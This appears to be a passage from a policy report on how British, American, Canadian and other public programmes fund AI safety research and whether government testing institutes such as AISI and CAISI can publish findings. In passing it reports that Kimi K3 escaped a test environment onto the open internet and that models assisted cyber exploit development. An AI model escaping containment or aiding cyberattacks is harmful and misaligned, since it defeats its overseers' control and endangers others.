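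The researchers can avoid the clause by waiting until the funding period ends. AISI recommended a period of four to six months for projects that it funds directly, and academic papers often take longer than that. But waiting does not help a team that hopes for another grant from the same department.

The published template includes a margin note in which an official asks a colleague whether to change or add to the section on defaults. A future version could easily exempt honest research findings from the disrepute clause, with very little downside for the government.

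### The company money

OpenAI's £5.6 million was enough for about 12 grants of average size and made up a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the new £12 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant.

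The timing supports OpenAI. Full proposals were due on 15 October 2025, four months before the company publicly joined the coalition, so researchers could hardly have shaped them to please OpenAI. They did know that Anthropic and Amazon were backers, because both were listed from the first day.

Each funder had the right to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's statement implies that it did not use this right, but outsiders cannot check. They would need the rankings of the 101 shortlisted proposals from before and after the new money arrived, along with any scores that individual funders gave, and AISI's announcement includes neither. The announcement gives the size of OpenAI's contribution but not of Anthropic's, Microsoft's or Amazon's.

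OpenAI could influence grant decisions without anyone changing the scores. AISI already depended on the company for access to models, and then needed its money to cover a shortfall in the grant programme. Officials in that position know, without being told, that a grant to a team famous for attacking OpenAI's products might make the next contribution less likely. The published process is good evidence that AISI had sensible rules, but it cannot show whether anyone considered that risk.

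OpenAI explains its giving by arguing that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas. There is a decent case for this division of labour, since a university can prove theorems without anybody's permission. It also suits OpenAI, because funding complexity theory and economics is less likely than funding red teamers to produce a headline about a faulty product, although a proof that the methods companies now rely on cannot work would be an exception.

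### The second round

When DSIT announced the winners, it promised a second round "due to open this summer". AISI made the same promise, and for a time the fund's website listed applications as expected to reopen in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

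One possible explanation is a lack of staff. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June 2026 that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined others to found Sequent, a nonprofit that will develop alignment methods for superintelligent systems. The alignment team had reviewed the applications and supported the grantees, so losing some of its members would have made another round harder to run. This is a guess based on the dates, and a lack of money is at least as plausible, given how hard the first round was to fund.

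For independent researchers, losing a funding round matters more than most clauses in the grant agreement. A team that has hired postdocs on a one-year grant needs to know whether there will be another. A government can also drop a round without cancelling any grants or explaining why, so its motive is even harder to judge than when it makes an ordinary cut.

### The October 2026 Budget

The British government did have money for AI safety in general. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would get £240 million from the June 2025 settlement. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added another £120 million. The Straits Times linked the new money to growing concern over security incidents during testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

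It is unclear how much of the £120 million will reach outside researchers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists its purposes as research, technical standards and testing new AI systems, but does not specify a share for grants. The breakdown in *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, does not specify one either. Between 11% and 14% of the new money would have covered the gap that Irving described a year earlier.

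Other parts of the package name outside recipients, but mostly for building defences. A £25 million challenge fund will support British companies and inventors in AI and cyber security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new government unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. The government will also spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models.

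The theory in the previous section suggested that a government with good information of its own has less need of outsiders. Consistent with that, the British government gave its own institute a large funding increase in the same year that its main grant programme missed a round. But a government that had recently been alarmed and wanted results quickly would likely do the same. AISI may still spend part of the money on grants.

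techUK had itself asked for more AISI funding. The trade body called the institute a source of credibility for Britain abroad, which suggests that at least some of the industry values a respected public tester.

### Other British programmes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets and power grids. The government announced the scheme at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and 20 projects won funding, according to AISI's *Grants*. AISI ran it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024). Britain's research councils traditionally follow the Haldane principle that researchers, not ministers, should choose which projects to fund. The scheme's subject is closer than alignment to the state's own use of AI, because the British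 state runs most of the country's hospitals.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. It focused on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. AISI wanted to fund research that would not happen without its money, which is the test economists apply to public grants.

ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its budget as £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. The programme's theory teams are designing a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, can describe a piece of the world and state what a safe system must never do there. A computer could then check a proof that a given controller obeys those limits. The recipients include universities and several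 researchers with no institution.

The programme's emphasis seems to have shifted from verifying AI to using AI to verify other systems. ARIA describes the theory work as preparation for verifying "Safeguarded AI systems" themselves, but the programme's headline aim is now to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and the track open for new funding is cybersecurity. The mathematics is largely the same for both aims, and neither was likely to embarrass ministers. ARIA lists some of the theory projects as closed, including one on the learning theory of AI safety, although they may have closed because they were finished.

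### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada paid for part of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, the institute that runs research for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, as well as computing power and expert support. The cash for the first year totals C$660,000. The four projects brought CIFAR's AI safety programme to 16.

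Three of the four project leaders already held research chairs from CIFAR. This is unsurprising, since Canada has a limited number of leading AI researchers and CIFAR supports many of them, but a scholar who relies on CIFAR for both a chair and a grant has more to lose by annoying it. CIFAR's wider programme covers more social issues than the Alignment Project does. In November 2025 it launched research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, and in March 2026 it awarded more than C$1 million for work on the social side of AI safety.

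Australia joined the Alignment Project in February 2026 through the AI Safety Institute in its industry department. AISI's announcement does not give the amount.

No EU body is on AISI's list of backers, but researchers in the EU can get British money. ARIA, for example, funds teams at the University of Pisa in Italy and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, pays for basic research through the European Research Council, and AISI let any university that could apply to that council apply to the Alignment Project too. The European Commission also has an AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Evidence of a model's faults helps a regulator do its job, so its interest in research differs from that of a ministry that promotes AI.

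| Programme | Amounts and recipients | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 20 projects | Announced 2024 | AISI |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 each, for universities and nonprofits | Opened March 2025 | AISI |
| Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Opened July 2025, winners announced February 2026 | AISI |
| CIFAR's Alignment Project grants | C$165,000 each for four Canadian projects | February 2026 | Brooks |
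| Safeguarded AI | £59 million for universities, other research groups and independent researchers | Running in 2026 | ARIA |
| AISI's own budget | £240 million | Spending Review, June 2025 | Civil Service World |
| AISI's own budget | A further £120 million, with no stated share for outsiders | Budget, October 2026 | HM Treasury |

### Findings a funder would not like

The best evidence that these grants leave researchers free would be another grant to a team whose paper had hurt one of the funders. Two of the Canadian projects could produce such a paper. Linglong Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying whether corrective training after release can make a model trustworthy or whether AI needs more fundamental safeguards. If corrective training is inadequate, that will be bad news for the developers in the coalition. Bei Jiang, at the same university, is working on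 ways to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. The method could be used to compare models, and a funder's model might rank last.

Neither result would harm the Canadian government much, so these projects are a better test of whether company money restricts research than of whether state money does. It is also early to judge the grants. Kong's and Jiang's first year of funding runs into 2027. The shortest British projects could have finished by autumn 2026, but the Alignment Project allowed up to 24 months, and the longest will still be running in 2028.

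## American public funding and its shift towards national security

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a call for research on AI safety. Two private donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, shared the cost. Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest private funders of AI safety research, contributed $5 million. Good Ventures was a foundation that worked closely with it. The call has since closed, and the main new American programme in the field, AI Forge, exists to serve national security.

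### What NSF paid for

NSF announced that the first awards totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. A Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. Most of the other projects dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or general machine learning methods.

The University of Virginia's project came closest to critical research. Its team planned to test existing self-driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and then improve the software to prevent those failures. A car company might dislike the testing, but it would get the improvements for free.

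NSF normally chooses its grants by peer review. Outside scientists rate each proposal on its scientific merit and wider benefits, and NSF's programme officers recommend which ones to fund. This is a form of arm's-length funding, in which experts, rather than ministers or officials with a stake in the result, choose who gets public money. The call narrowed the subject to safety guarantees backed by strong evidence, but researchers picked their own problems within that limit.

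NSF now labels its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* funding call "archived" and gives no reason alongside the label. Many calls end as planned, so the label is not evidence that anyone objected to the research.

No civilian programme of the same kind has clearly replaced it. The nearest is the Center for Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), an NSF-funded partnership of four universities. Ohio State's *Call for Proposals* (2026) announced CRAIG's first call in April 2026, for research on safe, accurate and accountable AI. Only faculty at the four universities can apply. Academics propose projects, and "industry members", which can include public bodies, choose which ones to fund. Members can therefore vote for other projects if they expect a study to make them look bad.

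Safety researchers may also be able to get funding through NSF's general calls for proposals. In August 2026 the agency announced 12 new calls worth more than $1.5 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*. They cover science and engineering broadly, and NSF described AI mainly as a tool for research in other fields.

### Money that NSF did not spend

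For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the White House asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF, well under half of the agency's 2025 funding, as Higher Ed Dive (2026) reported. Congress rejected the cut, and in January 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee released a bill with $8.8 billion for NSF, including money for AI.

NSF then spent much less on research than it could have. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that the agency ended the year with more than $1 billion not committed to any grant. It had committed $6.4 billion in research funds, down from $8.3 billion the year before. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in fiscal 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, a drop of 43% in two years. The New York Times put the amount NSF withheld at $1.4 billion, while a White House budget document from August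 predicted that $1.7 billion would be left.

NSF can still spend this money because it has two years to use its research funds, but it does not usually carry over such a large share. A spokesman told The New York Times that the agency was saving the money for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". Nature had reported earlier that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for research challenges run by the White House science office.

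A delay like this can limit research without any ban. Suppose reviewers rank 100 proposals, and NSF would ordinarily fund the best 25. If the number of awards falls by 28%, as it did between 2025 and 2026, NSF funds only the best 18. The teams in places 19 to 25 are rejected even if no official objects to their subject or reads their proposals. They also have very little to challenge in court, whereas a university that loses an existing grant because of its subject can challenge the cancellation letter.

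Grants are also less useful when they arrive late. A postdoc whose contract ends in June cannot wait for money that comes the following March, so the laboratory may lose the only person who knows how to run the experiment. In AI research, the model under study may also be out of date by then.

The delay also moves decisions from reviewers to officials. In an ordinary programme, the money goes to the proposals that reviewers like best, including some that no official would have thought to request. If officials save the money for a list of national priorities, proposals have to fit the list. Reviewers may still choose the best of those, but they never see a critical study that matches none of the priorities.

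The figures cover every science that NSF funds, so they do not show that AI safety was affected more than other fields. If a safety laboratory failed to get an NSF grant in 2026, the general slowdown is a simpler explanation than hostility to its work.

Congress might have been able to prevent some of this. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, spent their entire outside research budget of about $34 billion in the same year. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, which supplied the NSF figures, told AIP that the difference shows how important the restraints and directions Congress writes into spending bills are. On this view, a legislature that wants to protect research has to control how an agency spends its money as well as how much it gets.

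### How AI Forge works

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with NSF and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The programme would study how AI systems reach their decisions, how to keep them under human control, and how to protect them from attack. These are core subjects of AI safety research, although the administration favoured light regulation of AI.

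DARPA and NSF announced the AI Forge programme in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report that sets out the programme's research questions, justifies it with a version of the economic argument for public research. It argues that military users need AI that works in life-or-death conditions, but that companies neglect the problems this raises because solving them brings no quick profit.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA planned to update every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities are supposed to do the research.

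DARPA then used a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), to find out which universities were interested, giving them three weeks to describe their abilities. Only American universities, including military academies, could respond. Each could send one response, authorised by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. It also told universities not to respond if they could not agree to share their projects' intellectual property with other members of the forum, the body of universities, companies and agencies that runs the programme. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

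Universities then compete for one-year projects. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that a technology company runs for the programme, describes the process:

1. Riverside Research, the organisation that administers the forum, sends out the call for proposals.
2. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and then picks the winners.
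4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. At the end of the project, the team demonstrates its results to the council.

In its request for information, DARPA anticipated projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. In the first round the limit was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing costs, which teams estimated separately.

AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university is hard on large universities. The University of Pennsylvania was the first-named institution on two of NSF's 11 projects, and under this rule it could have led only one of them. A university with five good ideas can submit only one, though its researchers may join other universities' teams. The university must therefore choose between its own professors, and an administrator who hopes for more defence contracts has a reason to pick a proposal that defence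 officials will like, even if no official asks for it.

The rules also require lead researchers and their deputies to be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreigners may take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and get approval before the pitch. Many American AI laboratories depend on foreign students and postdocs, so these requirements probably exclude some good researchers and delay others.

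### Where the programme stands

The first round had closed by August 2026, when GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* later listed nine challenges for the second round, down from 15, and a fourth research area on how to justify continued trust in an AI system. In late November the page still described a schedule for 23 October as forthcoming and listed no awards. This is slow for a programme that DARPA advertised as fast-paced, but AI Forge was then less than six months old, so the slow progress does not mean that it has failed.

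The budget is also unclear. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, listed AI Forge at $40 million in a press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release did not specify who would pay or over how many years. If every project received the first round's maximum, $40 million would fund 26 projects. That would be a large programme by the standards of AI safety research, at well over three times the total of NSF's first awards.

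### The two programmes compared

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Researchers, within NSF's broad theme | Companies and government agencies, through a list of challenges |
| Who applies | Researchers through their universities, with several from the same university among the winners | American universities, with one abstract each per round |
| Who chooses | NSF, normally with outside scientific reviewers | The AI Forge Governing Council |
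| Who may publish | The researchers, normally without NSF's approval | Probably the researchers, depending on the subcontract |

The biggest difference is who chooses the research questions. A professor who applied to NSF had to persuade other scientists that an idea was good, while one who applies to AI Forge must also show that it answers a question companies and agencies have already agreed to ask. The list of questions changes every six months, so by the time a team finishes a one-year project, its natural follow-up may no longer be on the list.

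Less is public about who judges the proposals. GovSignals' description of the process does not name the council's members, but it lists 13 government sponsors, of which only NSF and CAISI are outside defence and intelligence. The council may well take advice from excellent scientists, since the rules mention a technical review, but it makes the final decision, and its sponsors want to use the results. This differs from NSF's usual model.

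AI Forge's terms seem fairly favourable to publication, and better than those of many contracts with industry. It classes its projects as fundamental research, a category for work that scientists would ordinarily publish, and encourages teams to release what they make under open-source licences. Anyone could then use a team's software, including to check a company's claims.

The subcontract is the weak point because it will determine whether anyone can review a paper before publication. DARPA's request for information asked universities whether they had ever signed such a contract within 30 days of selection. Those that had not were asked which terms slow them down, with intellectual property and "publication restrictions" given as examples. Asking about legal problems early is reasonable, but because speed is a priority for AI Forge, the question puts a university that fights for its professors'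 right to publish at a disadvantage, since it will look slower than one that accepts any terms.

### What security agencies ask and what they leave out

There is a strong case that AI Forge sustains the field. The administration has requested less money for civilian science and dislikes regulation, yet it is preparing to pay universities to study why AI systems deceive their operators, pursue the wrong goals or behave differently when tested. Generals have a practical reason to care, because an unreliable system could get soldiers killed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. A civilian agency that found the same faults would find it harder to get the military to listen.

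Defence money can also leave researchers a lot of freedom. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes a five-year, $7.5 million Defense Department grant to a multi-university team that wants to combine machine learning with logical rules. A professor with five years of funding can follow a surprising result much further than one who must give a demonstration after 12 months. The team also plans to release its software openly, and its work could make civilian AI more reliable too.

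The opposing case is that security agencies fund research on their own questions, while critical research often begins with a question they would rather not ask. For example, one challenge in DARPA's report concerns systems that keep learning after the military has started to use them, which gives attackers a chance to corrupt them. The report "takes the position" that the benefits outweigh the risks, and DARPA asks researchers to make such systems secure. A team that suspected the military should not use such systems at all would have to look elsewhere for money, though its study might be more useful than another way to secure them.

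The range of topics has also narrowed. One of NSF's 11 projects, led from the University of California, Los Angeles, aimed in part to prevent bias and discrimination in AI. None of AI Forge's 15 original challenges is about bias or discrimination. The welfare study described earlier would not fit well in either programme.

The companies' role in the programme is another reason for doubt. On its programme page, DARPA tells them that AI Forge will help them "expand national security credibility" and shape the methods for checking future AI systems. A company that helps write the test could leave out the parts its model would fail. DARPA might reply that the companies know best where their models break, and that their cooperation gives universities access to models that no professor could train. Both points are fair, but they are also why the list of questions should have come from a workshop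 that included some independent academics.

The evidence so far makes a stronger case for AI Forge as a funder of technical alignment research than as a funder of criticism of the state. Much of the mathematics that NSF paid for in 2023 would fit AI Forge's themes. The program gives researchers a new source of money for making military AI systems safer, but not for asking whether the military should have bought them. There is no sign that NSF would otherwise have spent the money on such questions, so it would be wrong to blame AI Forge for diverting it.

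### Public computing

Researchers whose question is not on any funder's list of topics may still be able to study it if they can get computing power. The National AI Research Resource is a plan to provide computing power as a public service. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, data, software and training from public and private contributors. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was among the pilot's first research topics.

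No developer can close a research team's account on a public computer, which avoids the main weakness of company credits for critical research. But a public computer cannot run the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so AI Forge's offer of both computing and frontier models is attractive.

Public computing is growing, but mostly to support science that uses AI rather than research on AI safety. In July 2026, NSF described the pilot as a foundation for its part in the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers a shared computing platform and commitments from more than 15 agencies. AI Forge's $40 million is less than 1% of the amount announced. ExecutiveGov also reported a $100 million NSF programme for regional computing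 hubs, which NSF likewise describes as support for AI-enabled science.

Safety researchers could benefit from these machines, since the chips used to design drugs can also be used to test AI models for deception. Their access will depend on who allocates the computing time. A committee that ranks proposals by their contribution to scientific discovery may put a study of a chatbot's faults near the bottom, even if every member thinks the study is worth doing.

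## Government testing institutes and their freedom to publish

Staff at AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States often get access to closed models before release, so they can find faults that a university team could not look for until later. Whether anyone else learns of those faults depends on the companies that provide the models and the governments that employ the testers.

### How a government institute tests a model

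The test of a closed model has five stages, and a company or a government can stop it at any of them.

1. The institute and the developer make a voluntary agreement. Either can decline, since no law requires one.
2. The developer gives the institute access to a model, ideally some weeks before release. It can refuse, or hand the model over too late for serious work. A government can also ask the developer to hold the model back from another country's institute.
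3. The institute's staff run their evaluations. The developer can release the model before they finish, and the government can cut the institute's budget or replace its director.
4. The staff tell the developer privately what they found. The developer decides what to fix, because nobody at an AI company has a legal duty to listen to the American centre, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.
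5. The institute publishes a report, or the developer describes the findings in its system card (the document that comes out with a new model), or the public hears nothing. The developer controls its own system card, and the government can tell the institute not to publish.

Open-weight models skip the first two stages, because their developers have no way to prevent a test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, as the American centre was then called, finished assessing it on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out nine days later. CAISI compared the model's results on sets of tasks with those of other models. Overall it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, an American model then half a year old. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American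 models. But it seemed harder to hijack or talk out of its rules than other Chinese open-weight models.

The report places models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. Appendices describe the methods, so CAISI is more open than NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* suggests. The article criticizes the agency for revealing little about how it evaluates models. Publishing the report also lets outside researchers dispute its numbers, which they could not have done if CAISI had shared them only in a private briefing.

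### From safety institute to CAISI

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created to lead federal work on AI safety, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six tasks, including testing developers' models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task is awkward for a tester, because foreign regulators would want to quote a damning report on an American model.

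None of the six tasks was to publish results. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but only "as appropriate". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the phrase in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). So CAISI published by custom and with permission, and had no legal duty to rely on when it lost that permission. It was still publishing in the spring of 2026, when NIST listed an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

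In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, but the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials acted once they realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the government. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

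Officials who were worried about a conflict of interest should have raised it before they appointed Burns, though it is reasonable to object to a company's former employee running the office that tests the company. He was removed after four days, before he had time to show any bias, and he had no findings to be punished for. His removal damaged independence indirectly, because every later director knew how quickly the White House could remove them.

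Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter states that the White House ousted him too, but other accounts describe a resignation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said the post had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI.

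### The halt to public reports

In May 2026 White House officials had CAISI take down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a 2 June executive order that gave security agencies a bigger part in testing. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. CAISI's staff kept testing models for the government's own use.

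Some officials thought that Cairncross mainly wanted more say over testing, and others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, sided with the centre and asked for it to have more resources. OpenAI may sincerely want to be examined, but it may also prefer a civilian office that it knows, and that works by agreement, to security agencies that could delay its next release. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it wanted critical reports about its models published.

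The halt fits the earlier prediction that governments will restrict publication more often than research, but it fits the official security explanation equally well. The work CAISI still published afterwards is better evidence for telling the two apart.

CAISI published at least two more assessments, one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and another on 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both cover Chinese models, and American officials are unlikely to object to criticism of those. But both models are also open-weight, so attackers can already study them and a public report reveals little more. A report on an unreleased American model might show attackers which weaknesses to target. CAISI also needed no agreement with the Chinese developers, so it had no promise of confidentiality to keep. Given these other possible reasons, the choice of models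 does not show whether politics influenced what CAISI published.

Khanna, relying on press reports, writes that CAISI stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Its key findings on GLM-5.2 cover abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship. Neither political embarrassment nor security easily explains the omission, because the results would have embarrassed Beijing, not Washington, and been of no use to hackers. The president's own plan had also asked for them. Perhaps a small staff ran out of time, or someone in the administration did not want to provoke China that month. Whatever the reason, a centre that publishes at the government's discretion can stop publishing even reports the government asked for.

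### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican party, who wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He noted that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the new assessments. Budd avoided criticising the order itself, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

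Democrats were blunter. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that on 3 August five senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for removing CAISI's directors, deleting the page about its testing agreements and blocking its reports. He asked for an answer by 1 September.

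Lutnick's department does not have a good record of answering such letters. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years or produced any documents, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her requests concern the whole department, not only CAISI. Members of the minority party cannot compel an answer by letter. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project did little better. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined in November to hand over key documents on its new testing framework.

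Under the condition for tolerance described earlier, a minister allows an unwelcome study if blocking it would do the minister more harm than the study itself. Questions from Congress are supposed to increase the harm from blocking a study, but here they seem to have increased it very little.

### CAISSI and the White House

At the end of September, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new policy, this one mostly changed the vocabulary. The list of tasks on the centre's NIST page matches the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI".

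A more important change followed in October, when the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, summarising a report by The Information, says Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be before the halt. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

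In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of this happening, but an informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because there may be no written record of who asked for a change.

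Others argued that working closely with the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a tester's independence doesn't make anyone safer if nobody in government reads its results, and CAISI's distance from power had not helped it much. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested at least one of them days before, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses, as NDTV noted.

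Britain also offers some support for this view, because AISI shows that a testing institute can be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute has far more money than its American counterpart.

The difficulty in the American case is that Cairncross, who told CAISI to stop publishing, is one of the two people its senior officials would answer to under the October plan. The move would probably give CAISI more influence over decisions and make it less likely to publish anything awkward. By November the money had not arrived, and the centre still had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.

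### AISI and CAISSI compared

Journalists have given different figures for the funding gap. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer wrote in July that AISI had almost six times as much as CAISI. The figures differ mostly because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, for a total of $15 million.

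Both ratios imply a similar British budget, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. The one-eighth figure better shows what the American centre can rely on, because a loan runs out and has to be repaid. Transformer's figure is better for what the centre could spend in 2026. Transformer's article predates the further £120 million that AISI received in the October Budget, and the Associated Press's ratio does not seem to include that money either, so the gap is likely to grow.

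AISI had just under six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it had less than twice as much money per employee. AISI also spends part of its budget on outside grants, which further narrows the gap in resources per tester. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

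Neither institute is a regulator, so AISI's advantage is its standing within government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on cyber security, and its findings inform regulators' work. No rule required American officials to heed CAISI in 2026, and several apparently ignored it.

AISI also has the stronger published record. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's testers may have been better or had more time. But CAISI may have reported its findings privately and the companies left them out, so the system cards are not a reliable measure of skill.

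The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a good example of a report that a company would not welcome. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the model on 17 July 2026, and it beat the best American models at some kinds of programming. Six days later AISI and CAISI published their results. Their tests included a benchmark that measures how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. In a passage that Khanna quotes, they reported that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". Any bank considering Kimi K3 could read that within a week of the launch. The warning about its safeguards looks well judged, because in August the model escaped from another organisation's test environment and reached the open internet.

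Publishing the report also carried little political risk. Moonshot could not retaliate by withholding its next model if that model was open-weight too, and the British and American governments had no stake in its success. A similar report about an unreleased OpenAI model would be much better evidence of AISI's freedom, because AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation for the next test. The weaknesses disclosed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards are closer to that kind of evidence, but the companies controlled the documents, and readers cannot tell which of AISI's findings they chose not to print.

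### How AISI lost early access

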